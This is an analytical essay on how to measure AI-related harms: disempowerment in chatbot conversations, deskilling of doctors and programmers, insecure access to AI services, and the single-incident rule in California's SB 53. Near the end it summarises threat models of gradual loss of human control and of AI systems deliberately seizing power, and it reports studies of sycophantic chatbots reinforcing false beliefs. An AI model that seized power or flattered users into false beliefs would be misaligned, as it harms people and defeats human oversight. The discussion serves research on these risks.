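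A defender of welfare measures can replace satisfaction scores with an informed-desire theory, under which a sidelined person loses welfare if she would want influence once she understood her situation and the alternatives. This works well for the voters who don't know that their votes are useless, but less well for people who understand all this and still don't care. Counting the desires people had before they lost influence would prevent adaptation from hiding the harm, but people born after the loss have no earlier desires to count.

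Another option is to put self-government on an objective list, so that Sidelining is a loss even for people who have never wanted a say. But it is hard to decide how much this loss should count. If each person lost a thousandth of a WELLBY for every year without influence, the yearly total for 8 billion people would equal that of the AI-written spam, which hardly anyone would call a catastrophe. With a minimum loss of 1 WELLBY per person, people who lived without influence for 80 years would have to lose at least an eightieth of a WELLBY each year for Sidelining to count.

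A hedonist can accept that nothing bad has happened to the people in Sidelining. This view is more reasonable than it sounds, because people without influence often end up poor or mistreated, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside when imagining a case in which they stay healthy and satisfied. If a third of those who refused Nozick's machine could not accept the stipulations of the thought experiment, reactions to Sidelining may be just as unreliable.

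The hedonist can still want to prevent Sidelining. Nobody could guarantee that governments and companies would keep treating powerless people well, so the loss of influence would make later suffering more likely. On this view, Sidelining is dangerous but not itself a catastrophe, and its importance depends on how likely it is to lead to suffering.

### Overruling people's own reports

The obvious objection to the idea of adaptive preferences is that it lets outsiders tell contented people they are mistaken about their own lives. This is insulting, and it could also be dangerous, because a government could use the same reasoning to dismiss people's complaints as false.

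Sen and Nussbaum's appeal to what people have reason to value doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism, because someone has to judge the reasons. The example of the women in Andhra Pradesh answers it better, because they revised their own view once they had more information and a realistic prospect of change, so nobody had to overrule them. The charge is much stronger when people have heard the case for wanting more and still reject it.

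Officials who treat people's contentment as proof that they need no say make a decision that is harder to undo than wrongly counting lost influence as a harm, since people who regain a say they don't want can ignore it. This is particularly true in Sidelining, where people who later changed their minds could never get their influence back. That is a good reason to protect influence even when few people ask for it, though it doesn't show that people are worse off without it while they remain content.

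### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people approve of AI systems that may be weakening their judgment. It examines conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The paper is about the disempowerment of individuals, whereas Sidelining and the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe concern humanity as a whole.

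They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the land is only scrub, pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill or taking someone's advice counts only if it has one of these three effects.

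A chat log rarely shows what a person's deeper values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential with a doctor's power over a patient, which may never do any harm. They sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case, the chatbot might confirm a delusion, or a user might hand over decisions in many parts of life.

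Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. It was also more common when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the chatbot, dependent on it or treating it as an authority. At the overall rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs.

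The model also checked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. It found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, but none of distorted value judgments. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships because of them. Others had sent Claude's words to a partner or relative and then said things like "it wasn't me".

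These rates are rough. To check the ratings, one person gave 50 conversations 350 labels, covering the three distortions and four aggravating factors. Opus 4.5 matched the labels exactly 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because always answering "mild" would come within one level in every case except the severe ones. In a separate check, the first filter wrongly removed about 12 per cent of conversations with moderate or severe signs of a distortion or aggravating factor.

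### What users thought of these conversations

To learn what users thought, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. These conversations also became more common over the period, though the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings.

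Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. People may recognise the harm once they have lived with the result, but the model often identified these cases from expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. The result for value judgments is especially doubtful, because the researchers had found no genuine examples to check that classification against.

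The study's best evidence against relying on people's approval is that users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Like the deceived businessman, they could not complain about a deception they hadn't noticed.

The thumbs-up ratings are weaker evidence against life satisfaction surveys, because a thumbs up expresses approval of a conversation, not satisfaction with life as a whole. Among the users who adopted false beliefs, the researchers noted lost money, damaged relationships and isolation, which could lower life satisfaction. A survey six months later might therefore detect harm that the ratings missed.

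The study could not test this because it examined each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. It captured harm to their lives only if they mentioned it, and had no comparison group that received different answers. It also covered only Claude, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

### Following people over time

An experiment that did follow people found a loss that would not have shown up in answers to a general question about mood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, many of which involved a questionable decision.

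People who used the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations, and more understood, than those who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. General emotional wellbeing did not differ between the groups using chatbots. In a separate test, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose the flattering chatbot over the other two, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

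The fall in social satisfaction was small, and three weeks is too short to show whether it would last. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not ask whether people later stood by the decisions they had discussed. In a longer trial, researchers could first record what participants value, then assign them to different chatbots and measure their life satisfaction a year later. They could then correct any false beliefs participants held and ask whether they still endorsed what they had done.

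If the people who regretted their choices were also less satisfied, measures of life satisfaction would show the harm, but late. If they were perfectly satisfied until they learned the facts, those measures would miss something they themselves consider a loss, and calling it a harm would not require an outsider to overrule them. If they knew the facts and still endorsed their choices, the case for calling them harmed would be much weaker. But people tend to justify past decisions to themselves, so the record of their earlier values would still matter.

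Nobody could run such a trial on Sidelining, because it leaves no comparison group. Smaller losses of influence would be easier to study. In 2013, for example, Michigan gave an unelected emergency manager most of the powers of Detroit's elected government. Researchers could compare residents' satisfaction in such cities with that in similar cities that kept local control. They would have to separate the effect of losing influence from the effects of the financial crises that led to the takeovers.

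## Do assumptions about human functioning hold when AI does the work?

Measuring what people can do, instead of how satisfied they feel, avoids being misled by people who are content after losing something important. But researchers usually infer opportunities from what people achieve, and they rely on four assumptions:

- What people achieve shows what they are able to do.
- Some similar people are unaffected, so researchers can compare the two groups.
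- Conversion factors, such as a person's eyesight or a town's library, are fairly stable and belong to the person or to society.
- Someone who is able to work can earn an income and has some bargaining power.

These four assumptions are reasonable for a flood, which affects a limited area and doesn't do people's work for them, but all four are doubtful for AI.

### Output without ability

A student who hands in a good essay may have had AI write it, so the essay alone doesn't show that the student can write one.

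Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the two with a few symbols. Y is the quality of the work someone produces with AI. K₀ is how well she could do the task alone before she started using it, and K₁ is how well she can do it alone afterwards. The change in her ability is:

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

AI companies' records cover millions of conversations, but they show only Y. Experiments can measure ΔK, but they usually include about a thousand people or fewer.

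In one trial that Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues studied about 1,000 high-school students and gave some of them a GPT-4 tutor for mathematics. These students scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent, with no detectable drop in exam scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions helped students learn.

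*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic of adults learning a skill for work. The 52 participants were programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

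The researchers also watched recordings of every participant's screen. The four people who left all the work to the AI averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so stronger learners may have chosen better methods. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and it tested whether people had gained a new skill, not whether they had lost an existing one.

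Other experiments have had mixed results. Fan reports trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which people who had used AI later scored about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it, enough to move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, people who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in a trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

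Cost may affect how people use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round.

Students' results in unsupervised tests can rise while their ability falls. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones.

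Song Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site that cannot stop people using AI. People who use AI to practise more and people who use it to avoid practice can submit equally good programs there. Two international competitions ban AI and supervise entrants in person, and their qualifying rounds seem to admit those who practise more and exclude those who avoid practice.

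### The colonoscopy studies

Evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, whether the AI was on depended on the date of the examination.

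The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

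AI may not have caused the fall. The two groups of patients differed in several ways, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that the statistical adjustments fully corrected for these differences. She also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the inspection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have missed more because they were busier.

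A newer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. This table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
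|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well afterwards as before.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both results are consistent with a modest loss of skill. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier figure (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing,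 which seems right.

### Lost skill and lost opportunity

A person's skill is what they can do unaided, and their opportunity is what they can achieve with everything available to them. The Polish doctors' skill may have fallen while their opportunity to find adenomas grew, because they had AI help on many days.

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Suppose it raised the Polish doctors' original rate from 28.4 to 36.5 per cent, while their rate without AI fell to 22.4 per cent. If p is the share of examinations with AI, they would do as well overall as before when:

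36.5p + 22.4(1 − p) = 28.4

This gives a p of about 43 per cent. AI was used in 53 per cent of the examinations counted after its introduction, so on these figures doctors would have found adenomas in slightly more patients than before. But the whole drop in detection would have been among the patients they examined without AI.

People can also lose an opportunity while keeping the skill. A translator whose clients switch to software can translate as well as ever but can no longer make a living from it. Slump and Sidelining are both cases of lost opportunity, and neither requires anyone to lose a skill. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that people can lose a skill without being disempowered.

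Losing a skill does reduce someone's opportunities if the AI might become unavailable, or if she needs the skill to notice the AI's mistakes. That makes the programmers' weakness at finding errors more worrying than a weakness at remembering commands would be. Some people also value the activity itself, so a keen amateur painter who could no longer paint would lose something that an excellent image generator couldn't fully replace.

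### No unaffected group

To estimate harm from AI, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, and they usually use a comparison group to find out:

Estimated effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose AI takes over most translation, and the share of translators with secure housing falls by 10 percentage points. The share of teachers with secure housing falls by 6 points, because former translators have applied for teaching jobs and pushed down pay. Researchers who use teachers as the comparison group would estimate that AI lowered the translators' share by 4 points, when it actually lowered it by 10 and the teachers' share by 6. If both shares had fallen equally, the estimate would have been zero.

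Murphy and Gardoni's method of estimating people's options from what similar people achieve has a related weakness. When a whole occupation loses its work at once, each worker appears to be doing about as well as similar people can, because those people have lost their work too.

The Polish study had no such comparison group. All four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so the study could not show what would have happened that winter without it. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that trials overstate AI's benefits, because doctors who have used AI may have become worse at working without it. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they used AI, and now find them in 30 per cent with AI and 22 per cent without. A trial run now would report a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection with AI is only 2 points higher than before.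 Zhou considers it hard to establish whether this has happened without checking if the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

Researchers can compare people randomly assigned to use AI or go without it for an afternoon or a school term, but they can't withhold AI from half an economy. The programmers who worked without it for 35 minutes went back to the same job market as those who used it. Fan concludes that existing evidence can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

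Governments could keep a comparison group for a while by introducing AI into schools or public offices in random order and testing people beforehand. Once every school has AI, only the earlier results can show what students could do without it.

### When a company owns the conversion factor

Access to AI can be a conversion factor. Suppose a blind man has a right to appeal against a benefits decision, but the decision arrives as a printed letter. An app that reads the letter aloud and explains it lets him use that right, much as eyesight would. Unlike eyesight, the app belongs to a company that can raise the price, remove the feature, close his account or go out of business.

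Something like this has already happened with medical implants. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a device that gave them limited artificial vision. Its maker, Second Sight, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it, so people whose device broke could no longer count on a repair. Governments can cut off access too. In 2023 ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data.

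Losing access to AI might leave people worse off than if they had never had it. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that withdrawing an AI system does not bring back the human judgment it displaced. In the colonoscopy example, the doctors' detection rate would rise from 28.4 per cent to 36.5 per cent with AI, then fall to 22.4 per cent without it. The evidence for such losses is thin, though. One of Frimpong's examples is a tool for scoring job applicants that Amazon dropped because it was biased against women, but he accepts that there is no public evidence of how it affected recruiters' judgment. The Norwegian doctors also did about as well after losing AI as before they had it.

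Access to an AI model doesn't guarantee that someone benefits from it. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Counting people with access to a good model would therefore overstate how many can diagnose well, because they also need to know when to trust it.

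Dependence on one provider also makes risk harder to estimate, because many people can be harmed at once. If a company shuts down a service that 10 million people use to manage their medicines, all of them lose it on the same day. An analyst who treated their risks as independent would badly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

### Able to work, but without bargaining power

Health and education are common indicators of what someone could earn, but they become less reliable when AI can do that person's work more cheaply. A healthy, well-educated person may be as able to work as before but unable to find anyone who will pay her to do it.

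A standard model of wage bargaining shows how she can lose out even if she keeps her job:

w = d + β(m − d)

Here w is her wage, d is the income she could get elsewhere, m is the most her employer would pay, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well she bargains. Suppose her work is worth 80,000 dollars a year to the employer, she could get 30,000 dollars elsewhere, and β is one half. Her wage is then 55,000 dollars. If AI becomes able to do the job for 40,000 dollars, the employer will pay no more than that, and her wage falls to 35,000 dollars. If AI costs only 20,000 dollars, the most the employer will pay is less than she could get elsewhere, so she loses the job. Her skill and health are the same in each case, and a survey that records only whether she is employed will show no change until she loses the job.

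Government payments can replace a worker's income, but they don't restore her power to strike, which depends on an employer needing her work. Losing that power matters a good deal if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them.

Losing the opportunity to work can also prevent people from gaining skills. Fan cites early studies showing that firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff. Economists have modelled the risk that nobody will then gain the skills that juniors learn on the job. A measure based on today's experienced workers would miss this loss for years.

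Being able to work has never guaranteed an income or bargaining power. Many people care full-time for relatives without pay, and many farm labourers work hard but have no bargaining power. Researchers should arguably have measured income and bargaining power separately from the ability to work all along.

### The case for relying on tools

People have always used tools, and few would say that glasses conceal a loss of ability. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. If they are right, taking AI away to test what someone can "really" do removes part of the ability being tested, as taking away Otto's notebook would.

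AI also gives some people abilities they had lost or never had. In 2023 researchers in California used a brain implant and AI to help a woman paralysed by a stroke communicate at 78 words a minute, compared with about 14 on her usual device. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system detected 87 per cent of cases of an eye disease without a specialist checking the images, so a clinic with no eye doctor could offer the test. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the work of reading the scans by 44 per cent. These women benefited whether or not the radiologists' own skill later declined.

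Losing an obsolete skill may harm nobody. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Kai Yao (2026) notes that most people no longer grind grain, steer by the stars or use logarithm tables, and accepts that AI will make other skills unnecessary too. But a student who writes an essay also learns to judge evidence, and that ability doesn't become useless just because AI can produce essays.

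To test this, Yao imagines AI that carries out every task perfectly. People would still have to decide what it should do, ask for reasons, object to decisions and refuse to go along with them. He warns that they could lose these abilities even as essays, reports and official decisions kept improving. This is a convincing reason for some people to keep the abilities, but a less convincing reason for everyone to, because Yao himself says that societies can spread the abilities among the people affected, professionals and public bodies.

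The case for tools is a strong reply to anyone who counts every lost skill as a harm. It is weaker on control, because Otto owns his notebook and people own their glasses, but an AI provider can cut off a user who misses a payment.

### Three repairs

Researchers could test people without AI, count only secure access, or measure people's power to contest decisions. This table starts from Murphy and Gardoni's short list for safety and shows how each option would change the number of people below the minimum in Slump and Sidelining.

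| Measure | Slump | Sidelining |
|---|---|---|
| Safety list alone | Up to 10 million | 0 |
| With tests of ability without AI | No change | No change |
| Counting only secure access | Up to 50 million | 0 or 8 billion |
| With power to contest decisions | Little change | 8 billion |

### Testing people without AI

The most direct way to detect lost skill is to test the same people without AI before and after they start using it. Sánchez wants researchers to measure clinicians' performance with and without AI. Withholding AI from patients could mean missed cancers, so doctors could be tested on recorded videos in which experts have already found every growth. Fan proposes randomly varying whether the AI gives people answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of their own attempt, and linking their chat records, with their consent, to later tests.

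Tests that ban AI would be unfair to people who rely on it because of a disability. Testing a blind student without a screen reader, for example, mostly measures her blindness. Yao suggests asking students to defend their work or adapt it to a new problem, which can test their understanding without banning AI.

The scores for Slump and Sidelining would not change, because neither case as described includes any loss of skill. Five years without work might wear down the skills of the 50 million people in Slump, but that would be an additional harm.

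The tests would be more useful for detecting what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls human enfeeblement. He fears that people could forget how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks the greater danger is that people will get out of practice at caring about things, committing to them and working on them together. Rousse suggests designing AI to support these habits but offers no way to measure their loss, which a skills test probably wouldn't detect.

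### Counting only secure access

Another fix is to count someone as having a home or medical care only if she could keep it after a company or government decided to withdraw it. Researchers could define this security by how likely she is to keep it or by who has the power to take it away.

Suppose a million people rely on an AI service to manage their medicines, and 100,000 of them have no pharmacist or relative who could take over. If the service has a 2 per cent chance of closing this year, the expected number of people left without help is 2,000. A measure based on power would count all 100,000 now, because the company could cut them off at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends this reasoning in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master can interfere at any time.

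In Slump, 40 million of the workers keep their homes and medical care after losing their work. If they are living on savings that will run out, or on payments that a government could stop, their access to both is insecure. Counting them would raise the total from 10 million people to as many as 50 million, or from 50 million person-years to as many as 250 million over five years.

The choice between probability and power matters most for Sidelining. People in that case are assumed to stay healthy and housed, so their probability of losing these things is zero, and the score based on probability is also zero. But whoever controls the economy and government could take away their housing and medical care, and nobody else could stop them. Measured by power, all 8 billion people lack secure access to both. This gives people who see no value in voting for its own sake a reason to count Sidelining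 as a catastrophe.

A measure based on power would count far too many people as harmed if applied strictly, because almost everyone depends on a landlord, an employer or a drug manufacturer, and did so before AI. It would have to count only people whose access to things such as housing, work or medicine had become less secure because of AI. Access would count as secure if it were legally protected or if the person had a real alternative.

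### Measuring the power to contest decisions

Yao recommends that institutions check whether people affected by a decision can get reasons they can use, reach someone with independent judgment, and refuse to use an AI system without being penalized. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of this, because a low number could mean either that officials make few mistakes or that appealing is useless.

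A better test might use deliberate errors. Suppose 1,000 volunteers agree to receive some wrong decisions without knowing which ones, and each gets one wrong decision. If 400 notice the error, 200 of those appeal and 150 get the decision corrected, the system has corrected 15 per cent of its errors. Of the 850 errors left uncorrected, 800 were never appealed.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why speed matters. According to Frimpong, about 26,000 families were wrongly accused between 2013 and 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation, according to reports that year. A test that measured only whether families could eventually prove their innocence would have missed most of the harm.

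Sidelining would score 8 billion on this measure, even if courts and complaints offices stayed open, because no complaint could change what the government or a company did. Nussbaum's list already includes taking part in politics, so adding the power to contest decisions would change it little. The addition would matter most for shorter lists that leave politics out.

The score for Slump would change much less. Most American employers can dismiss people for any lawful reason, so these workers had little power to contest a dismissal even before AI. A measure of harm should count only what they lost. French workers would keep their right to challenge a dismissal in court, but they might lose, because French law lists technological change among the valid economic grounds for dismissal.

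## Must a catastrophe be one event, and must it be permanent?

SB 53 would not cover Slump even if lost work and influence were measured better, because it, like the New York and Illinois laws, counts only harm from a single incident. None of the three laws takes account of how long the harm lasts.

### Why the law requires a single incident

*SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for a September hearing, gives no reason for the single-incident rule, but the bill's reporting duties suggest some. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the report must include the incident's date. Slump has no date because it results from the decisions of thousands of employers over several years, so a developer could hardly tell when the harm had passed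 the limit or how much of it was due to its own model. Business groups complained that 15 days might be too short to establish the facts even of a single incident.

The same analysis lists workforce displacement among the harms that AI has already caused, and calls loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users "more speculative". The Act covers the more speculative harms but not workforce displacement. One defence of this choice is that a government has years to respond to rising unemployment but only days to respond to a pathogen, so it needs advance warning of the pathogen more.

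Slow harm can also kill. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter estimated that men who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania in the 1980s still had a 10 to 15 per cent higher yearly risk of death 20 years later. Slump as described includes no deaths, but a real slump might cause some. If 4 in every 1,000 of its 50 million workers would normally die in a year, a 10 per cent increase would mean 20,000 extra deaths a year, as many as in Outbreak. None of these deaths would count under SB 53, because they would not come from a single incident.

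The rule can exclude fast harm too. Suppose a model acting without supervision steals 10 million dollars from each of 200 companies in a month. The total is 2 billion dollars, twice the limit. But the Act doesn't define "incident", so a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 200 separate ones, each below the limit.

### Harms that make one another worse

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how a catastrophe could develop without any one disaster large enough to explain it. The model makes three claims:

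1. AI causes several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The combined harm is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

The main argument that harms interact is that some weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can produce unrest and leave governments less able to act. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from much of the damage, for example by using a private hospital when a cyberattack closes the public one, so the people with the most power to fix a problem may have little reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

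These effects can also run in a circle. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation damages the way society functions, unemployment rises as a result, and alienated people become more open to disinformation. Bales puts no numbers on this, but a simple formula shows why the strength of the feedback matters. If the original harm is h, and each round adds a fraction r of the harm from the round before, then:

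Total harm = h + rh + r²h + … = h ÷ (1 − r)

The total is twice the original harm when r is 0.5 and ten times when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the circle stops it.

Bales describes three ways this could end in existential catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in a few states, companies or people. Humanity could gradually lose control through competition, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Or AI systems could deliberately seize power, which would be easier if society had already given them much of it and could no longer organise a response.

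A deliberate takeover would have an identifiable date, but reporting it to the Office of Emergency Services would be of little use by then. If people gradually lost power until they were in the position of Sidelining, there might never be an incident to report.

Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study. He concentrates on how things could go wrong and sets aside interactions that would help, such as a dramatic accident prompting stricter regulation that prevents other harms. The model therefore can't establish how likely a polycrisis is, but it does show that adding up separate estimates for each harm could badly understate the total.

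### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) similarly distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

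Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance and AI-generated falsehoods have destroyed most people's trust in institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too distracted to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

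Unlike Bales's model, this one always includes a trigger. SB 53 could cover the attack on the power grids, if the AI system acted without human oversight, but not the years of damage that made the attack so destructive. A healthier society might have survived it. An analyst who blamed the collapse on the attack alone would correctly conclude that power grids needed better protection, but would miss most of the problem.

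Toby Ord's definition of catastrophe excludes gradual accumulation. Kasirzadeh quotes him as defining it as a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in ...". Ord could defend this by saying that even a slow decline has a moment after which recovery is impossible. But people living through the decline might not recognise that moment, so it would make a poor trigger for a legal duty.

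Bales and Kasirzadeh both write about existential catastrophe, which is far worse than Slump. Kasirzadeh notes that the accumulative account also has a weaker version about catastrophic risk. That version is easier to accept, because many small losses can add up to a very large one without ending civilisation.

### Many causes and nobody responsible

An obvious objection is that accumulated harm has too many causes to trace and nobody in particular to hold responsible. Kasirzadeh responds to the concern that nobody could track or predict such harm by proposing that governments monitor each part of society for early signs of trouble, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She accepts that this monitoring still needs a lot of development. Public health and climate policy have faced the same difficulty for longer.

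Epidemiologists can estimate how many deaths smoking causes without knowing which ones. If p is the share of people who smoke, and R is how many times as likely smokers are to die of a disease, the share of deaths due to smoking is:

F = p(R − 1) ÷ [1 + p(R − 1)]

If 20 per cent of people smoke and smokers are 15 times as likely to die of lung cancer, F is about 74 per cent.

Courts have also found ways to divide responsibility. In 1980 the California Supreme Court allowed women to sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, without proving which company had made the pills. Each company could be liable in proportion to its market share. But this kind of justice is slow. Major studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the largest American tobacco companies didn't settle with 46 states until 1998.

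Climate scientists compare how often an extreme event would happen with and without human emissions. They found that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of the 2003 European heatwave. Assigning responsibility to a company is harder. A Peruvian farmer sued the German energy company RWE for about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, which roughly matched RWE's share of industrial emissions. In 2025, a German court accepted that a large emitter could be liable in principle, but rejected his claim because the flood risk to his house was too low.

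Public health has therefore come close to solving the problem for some products, while climate policy has made more progress on the science than on the law. AI is harder than either, partly because a model's effects depend on how it is used. One company may use a model to replace its staff while another uses the same model to train them. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and DES was the same drug whoever made it. AI also leaves few unaffected people to serve as a comparison group, as non-smokers do in studies of smoking, because it affects almost everyone in an economy.

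Some responses to slow harm don't require identifying who caused it, though. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically once unemployment, averaged over three months, had risen half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. This trigger is as clear as 50 deaths, and it applies whatever caused the rise, although in 2024 it signalled a recession that didn't come. Slow harm can therefore have a clear trigger, so the need for one doesn't justify a single-incident rule. The need to identify a responsible developer is a better reason for the rule, but it applies only to duties that fall on developers. A government could still measure Slump, call it a catastrophe and help the people affected.

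### How long the harm lasts

Whether harm comes from one event is separate from whether it can be undone. Outage is one event, and engineers restore everything within a year. A smaller hypothetical attack destroys the land registry of a poor region. It costs 5 billion dollars, a fortieth of Outage's losses, and kills nobody. But a million people can't prove they own their homes, and for 20 years they lack secure housing and their life satisfaction is 1 point lower.

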